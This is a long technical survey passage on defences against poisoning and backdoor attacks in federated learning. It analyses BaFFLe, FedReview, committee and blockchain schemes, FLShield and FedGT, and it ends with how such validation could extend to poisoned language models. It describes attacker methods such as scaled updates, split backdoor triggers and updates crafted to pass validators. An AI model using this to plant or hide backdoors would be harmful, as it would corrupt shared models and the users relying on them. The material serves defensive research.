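Their other, more serious objection is that a vote on the combined model can only accept or reject the whole round. If at least one attacker takes part in every round and the validators vote correctly, the server will reject every round and the model will never improve, so the defence will have turned the poisoning attack into a denial of service.

How likely this is depends on the share of malicious clients, $m$, and the number of clients drawn per round, $c$. If the server draws at random from a large pool, the chance of a round with no attacker is

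$$P(\text{clean round}) = (1-m)^c$$

The table assumes that every malicious client attacks whenever the server draws it, and that the validators make no mistakes.

| Share of malicious clients | Clean rounds, 10 clients drawn | Rounds needed for one clean round | Clean rounds, 100 clients drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1.1 | 37% |
| 10% | 35% | 2.9 | 0.003% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 165 | practically none |

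With 1% malicious clients and ten clients drawn per round, BaFFLe loses one round in ten, a tolerable loss. At 10%, training takes about three times as long. At 40%, the share Kabir and colleagues use in most of their experiments, BaFFLe would keep only about 18 of 3,000 rounds.

The last column shows a problem for large systems. Drawing more clients gives the attacker more chances to spoil the round, even though it usually makes the average more reliable. The problem is worse in a cross-silo federation, where every organisation takes part in every round. One malicious hospital out of twenty could stop training completely, and the other nineteen would not know which hospital to exclude.

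Möllering's experiments give some idea of how much losing rounds lowers accuracy, although the rejections were mostly false alarms. In two versions where the server tested the models itself, it rejected 82% and 91% of the honest rounds, and the final models were about 69% and 47% accurate, compared with the usual 78%. Accuracy was only loosely related to the share of rounds rejected. One version of the clients' vote rejected only 31% of honest rounds but still ended at 54% accuracy, with large differences between runs. Losing most of the rounds clearly reduced accuracy, but even the worst of these versions kept more than 200 honest rounds.

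In BaFFLe's defence, it was not designed for a pool in which 40% of clients are malicious. Andreina and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients drawn in any round are malicious, but with a 40% share, at least five of the ten clients drawn will be malicious in about 37% of rounds. Such a high share seems unlikely for a keyboard with millions of genuine users, although it is more plausible where an attacker can register fake clients cheaply, as Kabir and colleagues assume.

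The attacker's goal also matters. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor gains nothing from a stalled model, because users keep the last accepted version, which is clean if the validators have done their job. A few weeks without improvement would be a nuisance for a mature product such as a phone keyboard, but for a new model still learning its task, a stall is nearly as bad as the untargeted poisoning that the defence is supposed to prevent. An attacker who wants to sabotage such a model therefore only needs the validators to keep rejecting updates.

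The objection is therefore decisive for small federations and for systems that many fake clients can join. It is much weaker when attackers are rare and the server selects only a few clients at a time.

### What can the server do after a rejection?

BaFFLe's answer is to keep the previous model and draw new clients. This can cost more than one round. To avoid an extra exchange of messages, Andreina and colleagues have the same clients test the last model and then, if they accept it, train on it straight away. If the vote goes against the model, the clients who accepted it have trained on a model that the server is about to discard, so their work is presumably wasted too. When each rejection costs two rounds and 10% of clients are malicious, the share of useful rounds drops from 35% to about 21%. (Secure aggregation can handle clients who refuse to train. Möllering proposes treating them as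 participants who have dropped out.)

The server could sample fewer clients per round. With five instead of ten, the chance that none of them is malicious rises from 35% to 59% when 10% of all clients are malicious, and from 0.6% to about 8% when 40% are. But each accepted round would then use less data, and secure aggregation would protect each client less, because its update would be combined with only four others.

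The server could also keep a record of who took part in rejected rounds, which it knows even under secure aggregation. Suppose again that 10% of clients are malicious and always attack. A malicious client's rounds would all fail, while an honest client would have at least one attacker among the other nine clients in 61% of its rounds. The chance that an honest client's first ten rounds all failed would be less than 1%, so the attackers would soon stand out. If 40% of clients were malicious, 99% of an honest client's rounds would also fail, and the record would be nearly useless. Nor would it work against the attacker that Kabir and colleagues describe, whose fake clients each leave after one attack and are replaced by new ones.

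Another option is to repair the combined model instead of discarding it. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, lists several methods. One adds random noise to the combined model to weaken any backdoor, often along with a cap on the size of the updates. Others come from ordinary machine learning, such as fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean inputs hardly use. These others need clean data on the server, a requirement BaFFLe was meant to remove.

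The most direct way to save the round is to vote on each client's model separately. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), validators judge every submitted model, and the server removes those it considers poisoned and combines the rest. With one attacker, the federation then loses one update instead of ten. But validators now handle models from individual clients, which brings back the privacy risks that secure aggregation was supposed to remove, so CrowdGuard runs the checks inside trusted execution environments on the clients' machines.

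Removing individual models does not protect a round in which most clients are attackers. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024) describes an experiment with randomly drawn clients in which a backdoor's success rate rose gradually, with jumps in rounds where malicious clients outnumbered honest ones. If the server draws ten clients from a pool that is 40% malicious, attackers are the majority in about one round in six. A vote on the combined model could still reject such a round if enough of the validators were honest.

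## What happens when clients score each submitted model separately?

A client scores someone else's model by running it on its own examples and reporting how well the model did. The harder parts are deciding who should test which model and combining reports from clients whose data differ and who may be lying.

### Testing updates in small groups

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, proposed an early version. They judged that having every client test every update, though ideal, would take too much computing and traffic. Instead, their server shuffles the updates and averages them in small groups to form sub-models. In their example, 50 clients train in a round and the server forms ten sub-models of five updates each. It sends each sub-model to three randomly chosen clients. No client may test a sub-model that contains its own update, and the number of sub-models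 each client tests is capped so that one overloaded tester doesn't delay the round.

This method falls between voting on the combined model and scoring each client's model separately. If 10% of clients are malicious, most five-client groups contain no attacker, whereas a full round of 50 clients would contain none only 0.5% of the time. When testers object to a sub-model, though, the server penalises the whole group, including its honest members.

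A tester could report how many examples the sub-model classified correctly, but a malicious tester could then send a huge number to give a poisoned model more weight. Zhao and colleagues therefore have testers answer yes or no for each class: does the sub-model classify this kind of example correctly? The server counts the testers who report a problem and multiplies the sub-model's contribution by

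$$c = v\,\max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{4(r-1)^2}{(e-2)^2}\right)$$

where $e$ is the number of testers, $r \ge 1$ is the number who report a problem, and $v$ is 0.5. (A sub-model with no reports presumably keeps its full weight.) With ten testers, one report halves the weight, three reduce it to about 0.38 and five reduce it to zero. With three testers, two reports are enough to discard the sub-model. A single report only halves the weight because it may be a false alarm.

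Random assignment doesn't work when clients hold different classes, since a client with no pictures of cars cannot test whether a model recognises them. In the non-IID version, each client reports to the server which classes it has enough examples of, such as more than 100 pictures of cars. The server then gives each sub-model to clients that together cover the classes, and each client tests only the classes it holds.

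If too few clients hold some class, the server forms fewer and larger groups of updates. Suppose only five of the 50 clients have pictures of planes. The server then forms five sub-models of ten updates each, and one poisoned update may lower the score of the nine honest ones in its group. If only one client had planes, a single sub-model would contain every update, and clients would in effect be voting on the combined model. Zhao and colleagues avoid that extreme by assuming that each class is held by several clients.

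### How well did the groups catch attackers?

Grouping also interferes with model replacement. An attacker multiplies its update by about 50 to take over the average of 50 equally weighted clients. In a sub-model that averages only five clients, that is ten times too much, and the sub-model's accuracy collapses. If the attacker multiplied by five instead, the sub-model would behave like the backdoored model and might well pass the test, but it would count for only a tenth of the final average.

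Zhao and colleagues confirmed the first part of this with a scaling factor of ten. The sub-model did well on both the ordinary task and the attacker's task only when it contained exactly ten updates. They then tested the effect of a report when one of ten sub-models carries a working attack. Reducing that sub-model's weight to 0.75 did not stop the attack, but reducing it to 0.5, the penalty for one report, cut the attack's success to about 15%. A second report cut it to 10%. Halving the weight probably weakens the attack so much because model replacement depends on getting the scale right.

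These results are encouraging, but they omit the most important figure, how often an honest tester reports a poisoned sub-model. The experiments measured how scaling damages a sub-model and what happens after someone reports it. The method also has unresolved problems. For example, the formula for the weight divides by zero when two clients test each class, as they do in one of the paper's examples.

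### FedReview: ranking every model

*FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses reviewers to test each client's model individually. After the chosen clients have trained, the server picks an equal number of reviewers from the clients that did not train that round, so no client reviews its own work. The server sends every update to every reviewer, which exposes individual clients' updates to them. Each reviewer adds each update separately to the global model and computes the resulting model's average loss on its own training data.

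The reviewer must then guess how many of the models are malicious. It takes the median loss $\mu$ and measures the typical distance from it:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\operatorname{median}_c\,(\mathrm{loss}_c - \mu)^2}$$

Each client counts the models whose loss is above $\mu + k\sigma$, where $k is normally 1, and sends the server this count and a ranking of the models from worst to best. Using medians avoids a weakness of FedVal, in which one very large loss can hide other bad models.

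Suppose three reviewers test five models and get the following losses. Model E is poisoned.

| Model | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| E | 1.90 | 2.10 | 1.60 |
| Limit, $\mu+\sigma$ | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Models above the limit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Reviewer 1's median is 0.45 and the typical distance from it is 0.03, so the limit is 0.48 and only E exceeds it. Reviewer 3 has unusual data on which B does badly, so it suspects two models. The server takes the median number of suspected models across the three reviewers, which is 1, and gives each reviewer one vote against the model it ranked worst. All three vote against E, so the server removes it. The server keeps B because the other two reviewers did not suspect it. If reviewer 3 had lied and ranked E best, E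 would still have received two votes out of three.

In the main experiments, 20% of the clients were malicious, and each sent the average honest update reversed and multiplied by a factor $\lambda$. With eight honest clients and two attackers, a factor of 3 leaves the model advancing at a fifth of its normal speed, a factor of 4 stops it, and a factor of 5 makes it go backwards. As a result, plain averaging on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, reached 62% accuracy with a factor of 3, 18% with 4 and 0.35% with 5. The table compares defences at a factor of 5, when any malicious reviewers also lied in their rankings. ARFED is another defence that removes outlying updates.

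| Method | Purchase-100 | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.35% | 2.13% | 10.00% | 3.41% |
| Trimmed mean | 52.14% | 48.34% | 11.29% | 23.16% |
| ARFED | 49.96% | 62.78% | 66.19% | 51.43% |
| FedReview | 82.98% | 78.70% | 84.56% | 56.54% |
| Plain averaging, no attack | 85.45% | 81.06% | 87.76% | 62.46% |

FedReview lost only two to six percentage points compared with training without attackers, while the trimmed mean lost over 30 on every dataset. However, this attack is about as easy as any for a loss test to catch, because the poisoned models are clearly worse at the task. Zheng and colleagues chose it partly because the subtler MinMax attack did little harm even to an undefended system when clients trained for five passes per round. They report that an attacker who knew the defence also had limited success, and that in most settings accuracy on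 non-IID data was only 2% to 4% below that of an unattacked model. They tested only attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy, so the results don't show whether FedReview can stop label flipping or backdoors.

FedReview also removes honest updates when nobody is attacking. By definition, about half of the losses lie further than $\sigma$ from the median. If these are split evenly above and below it, about a quarter of all losses will exceed the limit, so FedReview will discard two or three models out of ten. This seems to do no harm on average. Without attackers, FedReview was 87.80% accurate on CIFAR-10 and plain averaging was 87.76% accurate. On FEMNIST, where clients' data differ naturally, the figures were 62.56% and 62.46%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the discarded updates were of low quality. Some may instead have come from unusual clients, and excluding those clients would hardly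 affect overall accuracy.

### Committees and blockchains

FedReview still needs a server to pick the reviewers and count the votes honestly. In several other designs, the clients do these jobs and record the results on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries no single participant can alter.

*A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents an early design that puts a small committee of clients in charge of each round. The other clients train and send their updates to the committee. Each committee member uses its own data to measure the accuracy of each updated model, and the median of these accuracies is the update's score. The committee records the updates that qualify, and the clients with the best scores form the next committee. *Blockchain-Empowered Cyber-Secure Federated Learning for Trustworthy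 Edge Computing* (2024) reuses this arrangement with few changes to the scoring.

Li and colleagues argue that if the first committee has an honest majority, no malicious client can ever join a later one. This follows only if honest members always give malicious updates low scores, but a backdoored model can score well on ordinary data. The elections may also favour typical clients. A committee whose members hold similar data will give high scores to clients with data like theirs, who then form the next committee. Li and colleagues accept that electing by score may worsen the uneven representation of data, but they prefer it to random selection because it makes attacks harder.

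In experiments on FEMNIST with 900 simulated devices, the committee system was about 90% accurate without attackers, within one percentage point of ordinary federated learning. It also withstood a higher share of malicious clients than median aggregation did, even when malicious committee members gave other attackers scores of 90% to 100%. But the attackers only added random noise to their updates, one of the crudest attacks.

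In *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), every client votes on every update after testing it with a shared judge model. Each client first builds a candidate judge. It trains the starting model on a public dataset and records how the gradients behave from batch to batch, using nine statistics such as the mean and the range. It condenses these into 45 numbers and repeats the process until it has enough examples of normal training. It then uses the examples to train an isolation forest, a standard method for spotting outliers. The clients choose one of the candidates as the shared judge in an encrypted vote.

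In each round, every client runs all the updates on the public test data, computes the same 45 numbers for each update and feeds them to the judge. The client then publishes a signed list of passes and failures on the blockchain. An update needs more than half the votes to be included in the average.

This test doesn't use the clients' private data, so the design again needs a suitable clean dataset. All honest clients apply the same judge to the same public examples, so they should reach nearly the same verdict. Voting therefore protects against clients who misreport the verdict, but it can't correct the judge's mistakes, as it might if each client used a different dataset.

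Carney and colleagues tested the system on telling cats from dogs, with a quarter of the clients malicious. Each malicious client mislabelled dogs as cats in 35% of its data. From the sixth pass over the data onwards, the judge caught 95% to 100% of the malicious updates. Its F1 score, which also falls when it rejects honest updates, was mostly 70% to 75%. If the judge catches 97% of malicious updates and its F1 score is 72%, it would also reject about 18 of every 75 honest updates.

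The global model stayed more than 98% accurate with up to 35% of clients malicious, but this is weak evidence for the defence because the model was pretrained on other images, the task has only two classes, and Carney and colleagues describe no comparison with an undefended model. The blockchain makes recorded votes hard to falsify, but their quality still depends on how well the clients' tests detect poisoned models.

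### Testing neighbours' models without a server

Decentralised learning has no shared global model. Each participant keeps its own model, exchanges it with a few neighbours and averages its own model with theirs. Poison can then spread from neighbour to neighbour. If everyone has four neighbours, each participant averages five models, so an attacker can shift a neighbour's model by any chosen amount by sending a model shifted by five times that amount. Sending one shifted by 25 times that amount causes the chosen shift in the model of a participant two steps away.

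In *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), each participant checks its neighbours' models in two stages. It first shortlists the models whose parameters are closest to its own, then tests those on some of its own training examples and keeps the ones that perform best. The first stage takes little computation and removes crude attacks, which leaves fewer models for the more computationally demanding second stage. The second stage is meant to catch poisoned models whose parameters are close to those of honest ones.

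This has an advantage over the committee designs because each participant acts only on its own test. No other validator can lie to it, and it doesn't need most of its neighbours to be honest. *Basil* (2021) uses a similar test in a ring of participants. Each participant receives models from several predecessors and continues training the model with the lowest loss on the participant's own data.

When clients score each model separately, nobody with different data can correct a client's judgement. Guo and colleagues assume that everyone's data come from the same distribution. If they don't, a hospital that treats only adults might reject a children's hospital's model twice, first because the parameters are far from its own and then because the model does worse on adults. The adult hospital's model would then never learn to diagnose children.

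### What a single score hides

FedReview, Li and colleagues' committee and the neighbour tests all judge a model by its overall loss or accuracy, which can change little even when an attack badly damages a single class. When Kabir and colleagues ran label flipping on CIFAR-10, recall on the attacked class was 51% with no defence and 84% with every malicious update removed, while overall accuracy was 76% and 79% respectively. With a backdoor, overall accuracy differed between the two cases by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

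Honest validators may also see different amounts of damage. Suppose half of each validator's examples come from one of ten clothing classes and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. Poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on coats by 40 percentage points. A validator whose main class is coats sees overall accuracy fall by 20 points, while one whose main class is shoes sees it fall by about two. If only one of ten validators specialises in coats, a median score or a majority vote will outweigh the only validator whose data clearly reveal the attack.

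Medians and majority votes are meant to neutralise validators who lie, but they can also work against honest validators with rare data because they do not distinguish between the two. When Kabir and colleagues reduced validators' reports to overall losses, they found that some groups of validators with the same main class agreed among themselves and disagreed with the rest.

Zheng and colleagues partly address the problem by having reviewers with non-IID data test models on a sample with equal numbers from each class, so that a reviewer's most common class does not dominate the result. However, a reviewer with no coat examples cannot include any in the sample, and averaging over ten balanced classes still dilutes damage to one of them by a factor of ten.

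Kabir and colleagues criticise both BaFFLe and the method in *Shielding Collaborative Learning* for missing targeted attacks, but they are wrong about the second method. Its testers answer separately for each class, and in the non-IID version the server looks for testers who hold the relevant classes. Zhao and colleagues also designed their experiments around targeted attacks. They relabelled ones as fives on MNIST, mislabelled a small share of network-intrusion records as normal traffic, and trained the model to classify certain cars as birds on CIFAR-10. A tester with plenty of handwritten ones should notice a model that reads them as fives. *Model Poisoning Defense on Federated Learning* (2020), which also validates each client's model, reports a large reduction in the success of attacks on a single class.

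The criticism is stronger for backdoors. A model that mislabels only green cars still recognises most cars, so an honest tester would answer "yes" for the class. Zhao and colleagues rely on the attacker's scaling of the update to expose the backdoor, arguing that a large factor lowers ordinary accuracy and a small one makes the attack fail. But an attacker who spreads the work over many clients or rounds may not need a large factor. Yes-or-no answers are also coarse, so a small drop in accuracy on one class could pass. Zhao and colleagues treat an update as poisoned if its accuracy is "much lower" than the global model's, but they give no exact threshold.

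One remedy is to measure the loss for each class and judge a model by its worst result. When Kabir and colleagues averaged over the classes in their system instead, recall on the class under attack fell from 84% to 73%. In their tests, the defence failed when validators received individual models, with nothing mixed in from other clients. A model trained on one client's data tends to generalise poorly, which makes honest models harder to tell from malicious ones.

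## How can models be tested in mixtures instead of one by one?

In FLShield, which Kabir and colleagues presented at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the server blends several clients' updates into a representative model, and validators test the blend instead of any single client's model. Blending is meant to overcome the poor generalisation of single-client models. It should also make it harder for validators to reconstruct a client's training data, which Choi and colleagues try to prevent by encrypting the test.

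Zhao and colleagues also tested updates in groups, but their server formed the groups at random, so one poisoned update could distort the score of several honest ones. FLShield instead blends similar updates. Attackers with the same goal tend to send similar updates, so most of the poisoned updates should end up in the same few blends.

### Two ways to build a mixture

In the per-client version, the server builds one mixture around each client's update $U_i$:

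$$E_i = G + (1-\tau)\,U_i + \tau\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq i} s_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert U_i\rVert}{\lVert U_j\rVert}\,U_j}{\sum_{j\neq i} s_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert U_i\rVert}{\lVert U_j\rVert}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \max\big(0, \cos(U_i, U_j)\big)$$

Kabir and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.75, so a quarter of the mixture comes from the client's own update and the rest from the other clients. The weight $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between two clients' updates, with negative values set to zero as in FLTrust, but it doesn't require a reference update from the server. The ratio of lengths halves the weight of an update that is twice as long, so an attacker gains little by scaling up.

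A fifth client, whose update is (1, 0), joins the four clients in the FLTrust example, whose updates are (0.8, 0.6), (1.2, −0.9), (−10, 0) and (6, 8). To build the fifth client's mixture, the server gives the other four updates weights of 0.8, 0.53, 0 and 0.06, so their weighted average is about (1.18, 0.34). With the fifth client's own update included, the mixture moves the global model by about (1.13, 0.26). The reversed update, (−10, 0), has no effect, and the attacker who sent (6, 8) has about 4% of the weight among the other clients.

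The formula fails for a client whose update agrees with no other client's, such as (−10, 0) here, because all the weights are then zero. An implementation would have to handle that case separately.

In the cluster version, the server sorts the updates into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each item in the cluster whose average is closest. It tries from two clusters up to half the number of clients and keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer the updates lie to their own cluster than to the next one. The server then adds each cluster's average update to the global model to make one mixture per cluster.

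Kabir and colleagues recommend the per-client version for small systems and the cluster version for large ones. With 25 clients in a round, the per-client version produces 25 mixtures to test and the cluster version at most 12. Clusters are less reliable when there are few clients, because honest and malicious updates are more likely to end up together. K-means can also put one unusual client in a cluster of its own. Validators would then receive that client's model unmixed, so blending would not help the kind of client that filters tend to misjudge.

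### Scoring a mixture by its worst class

Each validator receives the previous global model $G$ and a mixture $E$, and measures how much the mixture lowers the loss on each class. For class $k$, validator $v$ reports

$$\ell_k(E, v) = \frac{1}{|D_{v,k}|}\sum_{x \in D_{v,k}} \big[\,L(G, x) - L(E, x)\,\big]$$

where $D_{v,k}$ is the validator's sample of that class and $L$ is the loss. Kabir and colleagues call the full list of these numbers the loss impact per class. A positive entry means that the mixture does better than the old model on that class, and a negative one means that it does worse. Clients set aside 30% of their data for these tests. A validator uses between 10 and 30 examples per class and leaves the entry blank if it has too few, and the server fills in the blanks with estimates based on the other entries.

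The server then discards reports that look false, averages the rest class by class, and takes the lowest average as the mixture's score. It ranks the mixtures by score and keeps the top half.

Suppose there are three classes. An honest mixture lowers the loss on them by 0.10, 0.08 and 0.09, while a poisoned mixture lowers it by 0.20 on the first two and raises it by 0.05 on the third. The poisoned mixture has the higher mean improvement, about 0.12 against 0.09, but it ranks lower when mixtures are judged by their worst class, with −0.05 against 0.08. Label flipping would be expected to produce this pattern because it damages one class and leaves the others free to improve. When Kabir and colleagues ranked mixtures by the mean on CIFAR-10, about a fifth of the malicious updates got through.

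They also tried measuring the change in accuracy for each class instead of loss. About 26% of the malicious mixtures then passed, compared with none when they used loss, and recall on the attacked class fell from 89% to 25%. Loss is more sensitive because it depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct label. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still gives the right answer, so accuracy stays the same, but the loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.51.

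Scoring each class separately also makes honest validators agree. In one experiment, half of each validator's examples came from a single clothing class. The average distance between two validators' reports was 0.0126 if they had the same main class and 0.0128 if they did not. Kabir and colleagues conclude that the reports do not depend on how a validator's data are distributed. This conclusion is too general, because the validators had different proportions of coats but all the coats came from the same collection of pictures. Two hospitals might have the same share of pneumonia cases and still report different losses if one treats children and the other adults.

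The server keeps only the top half of the mixtures, on the assumption that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. It therefore discards about half of the mixtures even when every client is honest. Half of the mixtures correspond to half of the clients in the per-client version, but not necessarily in the cluster version. Suppose six honest clients send similar updates, while four attackers send updates very different from the honest ones and from each other. K-means could then form five clusters, four of them malicious, and a server that keeps two or three clusters would have to accept at least one attacker. Kabir and colleagues designed attacks against their own defence, but these attacks changed the validators' reports and did not spread the poisoned updates over many clusters.

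### Why mixing helps

FLShield fails on unmixed models, where $\tau$ is zero, probably in part because it judges a model by its worst class, and the lowest of several noisy numbers can be low by chance.

Suppose honest training lowers the loss by an average of 0.10 in each of ten classes, but the results for a single client's model typically differ from that figure by about 0.10. In the worst of the ten classes, an honest model will then usually raise the loss by about 0.05, so a poisoned model that raises the loss on cars by 0.05 would look no worse. If mixing models reduced the typical variation to 0.03, an honest mixture would usually lower the loss by about 0.05 even in its worst class, and a mixture that raised the loss on cars by 0.05 would stand out.

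But mixing also dilutes poison, so it helps only if attackers' updates are mixed mostly with one another. Suppose four of ten clients are malicious. If every update had equal weight in everyone else's mixture, attackers would supply 50% of a malicious client's mixture and 33% of an honest client's, and the two would be hard to tell apart. If updates from the same kind of client, malicious or honest, counted three times as much as updates from the other kind, the shares would be 70% and 16%.

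Kabir and colleagues found that honest updates were on average closer to other honest updates than to malicious ones, with both IID and non-IID data. In one round on CIFAR-10 with 100 per-client mixtures and unevenly distributed data, a mixture's score fell as the attackers' share of it rose, and every mixture that came mostly from attackers ranked in the bottom half. Of the four clustering algorithms they compared for the cluster version, k-means produced the purest clusters overall.

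A lone attacker is harder to detect because no other client's poison can reinforce its own, and three quarters of its mixture would come from honest clients. When Kabir and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST from 10% to 45%, performance did not drop noticeably. With 25 clients per round, though, even 10% usually means two or three attackers. A lone attacker who got through would do less harm, because the server limits the length of each update.

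Once the server has chosen the best mixtures, it takes the local updates that went into them, clips them in much the same way as FLAME does, and averages them with equal weight. Even a good mixture contains a small share of malicious updates, so the server doesn't save a step by averaging the mixtures directly. In a backdoor experiment on CIFAR-10, malicious updates made up 8.6% of the accepted mixtures. Backdoor accuracy reached 51% when the server averaged the mixtures, compared with 0.43% when it averaged the underlying local updates.

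### Results against three kinds of attack

Kabir and colleagues tested FLShield on Fashion-MNIST, E-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the loan records. The image datasets had 100 clients each. The loan records were split among 51 clients, one for each part of the United States in the data, which made them naturally non-IID. About 40% of the clients were malicious. The model had some clean training before the attack began, at round 36 of 150 on Fashion-MNIST and at round 201 of 300 on the loan records.

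The attackers used a backdoor, an untargeted attack and the label flips described earlier. For the backdoor, they split the trigger pattern into four parts and each attacker trained on one part, so no single client's data contained the whole trigger. In the untargeted attack, they sent the average honest update with its sign reversed. The perfect filter in the table again means removing every malicious update by hand.

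| Attack and measure | No defence | FLAME | FLShield, clusters | FLShield, per client | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, recall: Fashion-MNIST | 36.93% | 42.04% | 84.00% | 80.95% | 81.97% |
| Label flipping, recall: E-MNIST | 64.36% | 78.20% | 99.28% | 99.11% | 99.26% |
| Label flipping, recall: CIFAR-10 | 50.65% | 48.92% | 81.10% | 83.60% | 83.60% |
| Label flipping, recall: loan records | 47.64% | 82.18% | 97.37% | 97.70% | 95.93% |
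| Backdoor accuracy: Fashion-MNIST | 56.15% | 6.17% | 3.25% | 5.13% | 3.03% |
| Backdoor accuracy: CIFAR-10 | 66.27% | 4.68% | 1.73% | 1.69% | 2.75% |
| Untargeted, main accuracy: Fashion-MNIST | 31.56% | 86.59% | 85.33% | 85.13% | 85.41% |
| Untargeted, main accuracy: CIFAR-10 | 15.28% | 79.62% | 80.76% | 80.76% | 79.08% |

Both versions of FLShield came within about 2.5 percentage points of the perfect filter in every row. They beat FLAME by a large margin against label flipping and a small one against the backdoor, but FLAME did slightly better against the untargeted attack on Fashion-MNIST. The strongest evidence for testing mixtures therefore comes from attacks on a single class, which the worst-class score is designed to detect.

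FLShield beat the perfect filter in several rows. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to FLShield also removing honest updates that generalise poorly. That may be right, but some of these gaps are small enough to be noise. The per-client version's recall under label flipping on CIFAR-10 was 83.6% in the main results and 88.7% in the comparison of loss with accuracy, which suggests that results can vary by several points between runs.

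The per-client version did worst against the backdoor on the loan records, while the cluster version stayed close to the perfect filter. *FLShield* leaves the loan records out of its table of backdoor results, and Kabir and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that borrowers differ between states, so honest updates resemble each other less and the similarity weights let more poison into honest mixtures. Another is that smaller states may have too few examples of rare loan outcomes to fill in their reports. The result matters because the loan records are the only data in the study that were naturally divided between clients.

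When the researchers divided the data unevenly themselves, using either of the two usual methods for making data non-IID, FLShield performed about as well as the perfect filter against label flipping on Fashion-MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, both versions rejected every malicious update when the validators were honest. If the ten clients in each round were drawn at random, attackers would again be the majority in about one round in six. In the per-client version, a server that keeps five of the ten mixtures would then have to accept at least one attacker, so Kabir and colleagues presumably kept the number of attackers in each round below half. An operator could not do that without knowing who the attackers were, so FLShield would probably accept some malicious updates in a real system with so many malicious clients.

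### Testing overlapping groups

FLShield's server must compare individual updates before mixing them, so it cannot use ordinary secure aggregation, although it could compare them under encryption. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) tests mixtures in a way that shows the server only the combined update of each group. It borrows from group testing, in which a laboratory pools samples from many people so that it needs fewer tests to find the few who are infected.

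In a simple version, six clients form a grid of two rows and three columns. The server tests the combined update for each row and each column, five in all. If only the first row and the second column fail, the attacker must be the client where they cross. With two attackers in different rows and columns, both rows and two columns fail, which leaves four suspects. Xhemrishi and colleagues use a decoding procedure to infer from the pattern of results which clients are probably malicious, then train on the remaining clients' updates.

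The operator can choose the size, number and overlap of the groups. If each group has only one client, the server sees every client's update, as in unprotected federated learning. Putting all clients in one group is ordinary secure aggregation, which makes it impossible to single anyone out. Xhemrishi and colleagues report that FedGT did significantly better in several settings than a private defence based on the geometric median, a generalisation of the ordinary median to many dimensions.

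FedGT does not need to group similar updates together, so differences between honest clients should disrupt the grouping less. But each group still needs a test that can distinguish a poisoned mixture from an honest one. If an attack barely changes a combined model's score, even well-designed groups will not reveal the attacker.

### Is validation the only reliable defence?

Kabir and colleagues conclude that they have shown validation to be "the sole reliable defense strategy" against poisoning in federated learning. Their experiments do not establish this, because they compared FLShield with only four other defences and so cannot rule out every other way of defending a model. They wrote their own versions of three of those four, including FLAME.

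Some defences that do not test models on data also did well in their own results. FLAME did well in the table, and a defence based on the geometric median reached 87.15% accuracy under the untargeted attack on Fashion-MNIST, the highest of any method. But the geometric median defence was useless against the Fashion-MNIST backdoor, where backdoor accuracy was 91%, higher than with no defence. Which defence is reliable seems to depend heavily on the attack.

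A defence can work without finding the attackers. *FLAME* (2021) describes a test on network traffic from smart devices in which 80 of 200 clients were malicious. The attackers made their models resemble honest ones, and the filter caught only 5.68% of them. Backdoor accuracy still fell from 100% to 0%. According to the paper, staying close to honest models weakened the poison so much that the noise added by the server removed it. The defence's own designers ran this test on one kind of data, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that a server has to validate models to stop a backdoor.

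GShield, a more recent example, learns the normal direction of honest updates. It did well against label flipping, the attack FLAME failed against, but Sameera and colleagues did not compare it with FLShield, so nobody knows yet which is better.

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) supports a different part of Kabir and colleagues' case. Its researchers could design an attack that easily broke each existing defence they evaluated. Their attacker has full information and chooses a method to suit the type of defence, such as scaling an update or moving it part of the way towards the honest ones. If this holds generally, Kabir and colleagues are right to distrust the older defences. But it is also a reason to doubt any claim that one type of defence is enough. Kabir and colleagues' own adaptive attacks varied the amount of poisoned data but otherwise concentrated on falsifying reports, so we don't yet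 know how FLShield would fare against updates designed to pass its worst-class test.

With 40% of clients malicious and a mix of attacks, FLShield's cluster version was the most consistent of the defences that Kabir and colleagues compared. That consistency is useful to an operator who doesn't know which attack to expect.

### Can validators test language models?

FLShield's score depends on having a short list of classes, and Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that extending it to text generation or recommendation seems challenging. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Treating every token as a class would create far too many classes. Covenant-72B, a language model from 2026, has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens. Even ten examples of each would come to 2.6 million, and most validators' own text would contain few or no examples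 of many tokens.

The loss on the worst-predicted token would also be a poor measure of harm. A model trained to give dangerous medical advice can give it in ordinary words that it still uses correctly elsewhere. A sentence also usually has many acceptable continuations, so a high loss does not necessarily mean the model is wrong.

If validators used the average loss over all their text, damage to one topic would be as easy to miss as damage to one class of images. As a compromise, they might divide the text by language, subject or task and judge a model by its worst group, which would keep the logic of FLShield's score. But somebody would have to choose the groups in advance, and an attacker could pick a behaviour that has little effect on any of them, such as praising one company whenever a user asks for a recommendation.

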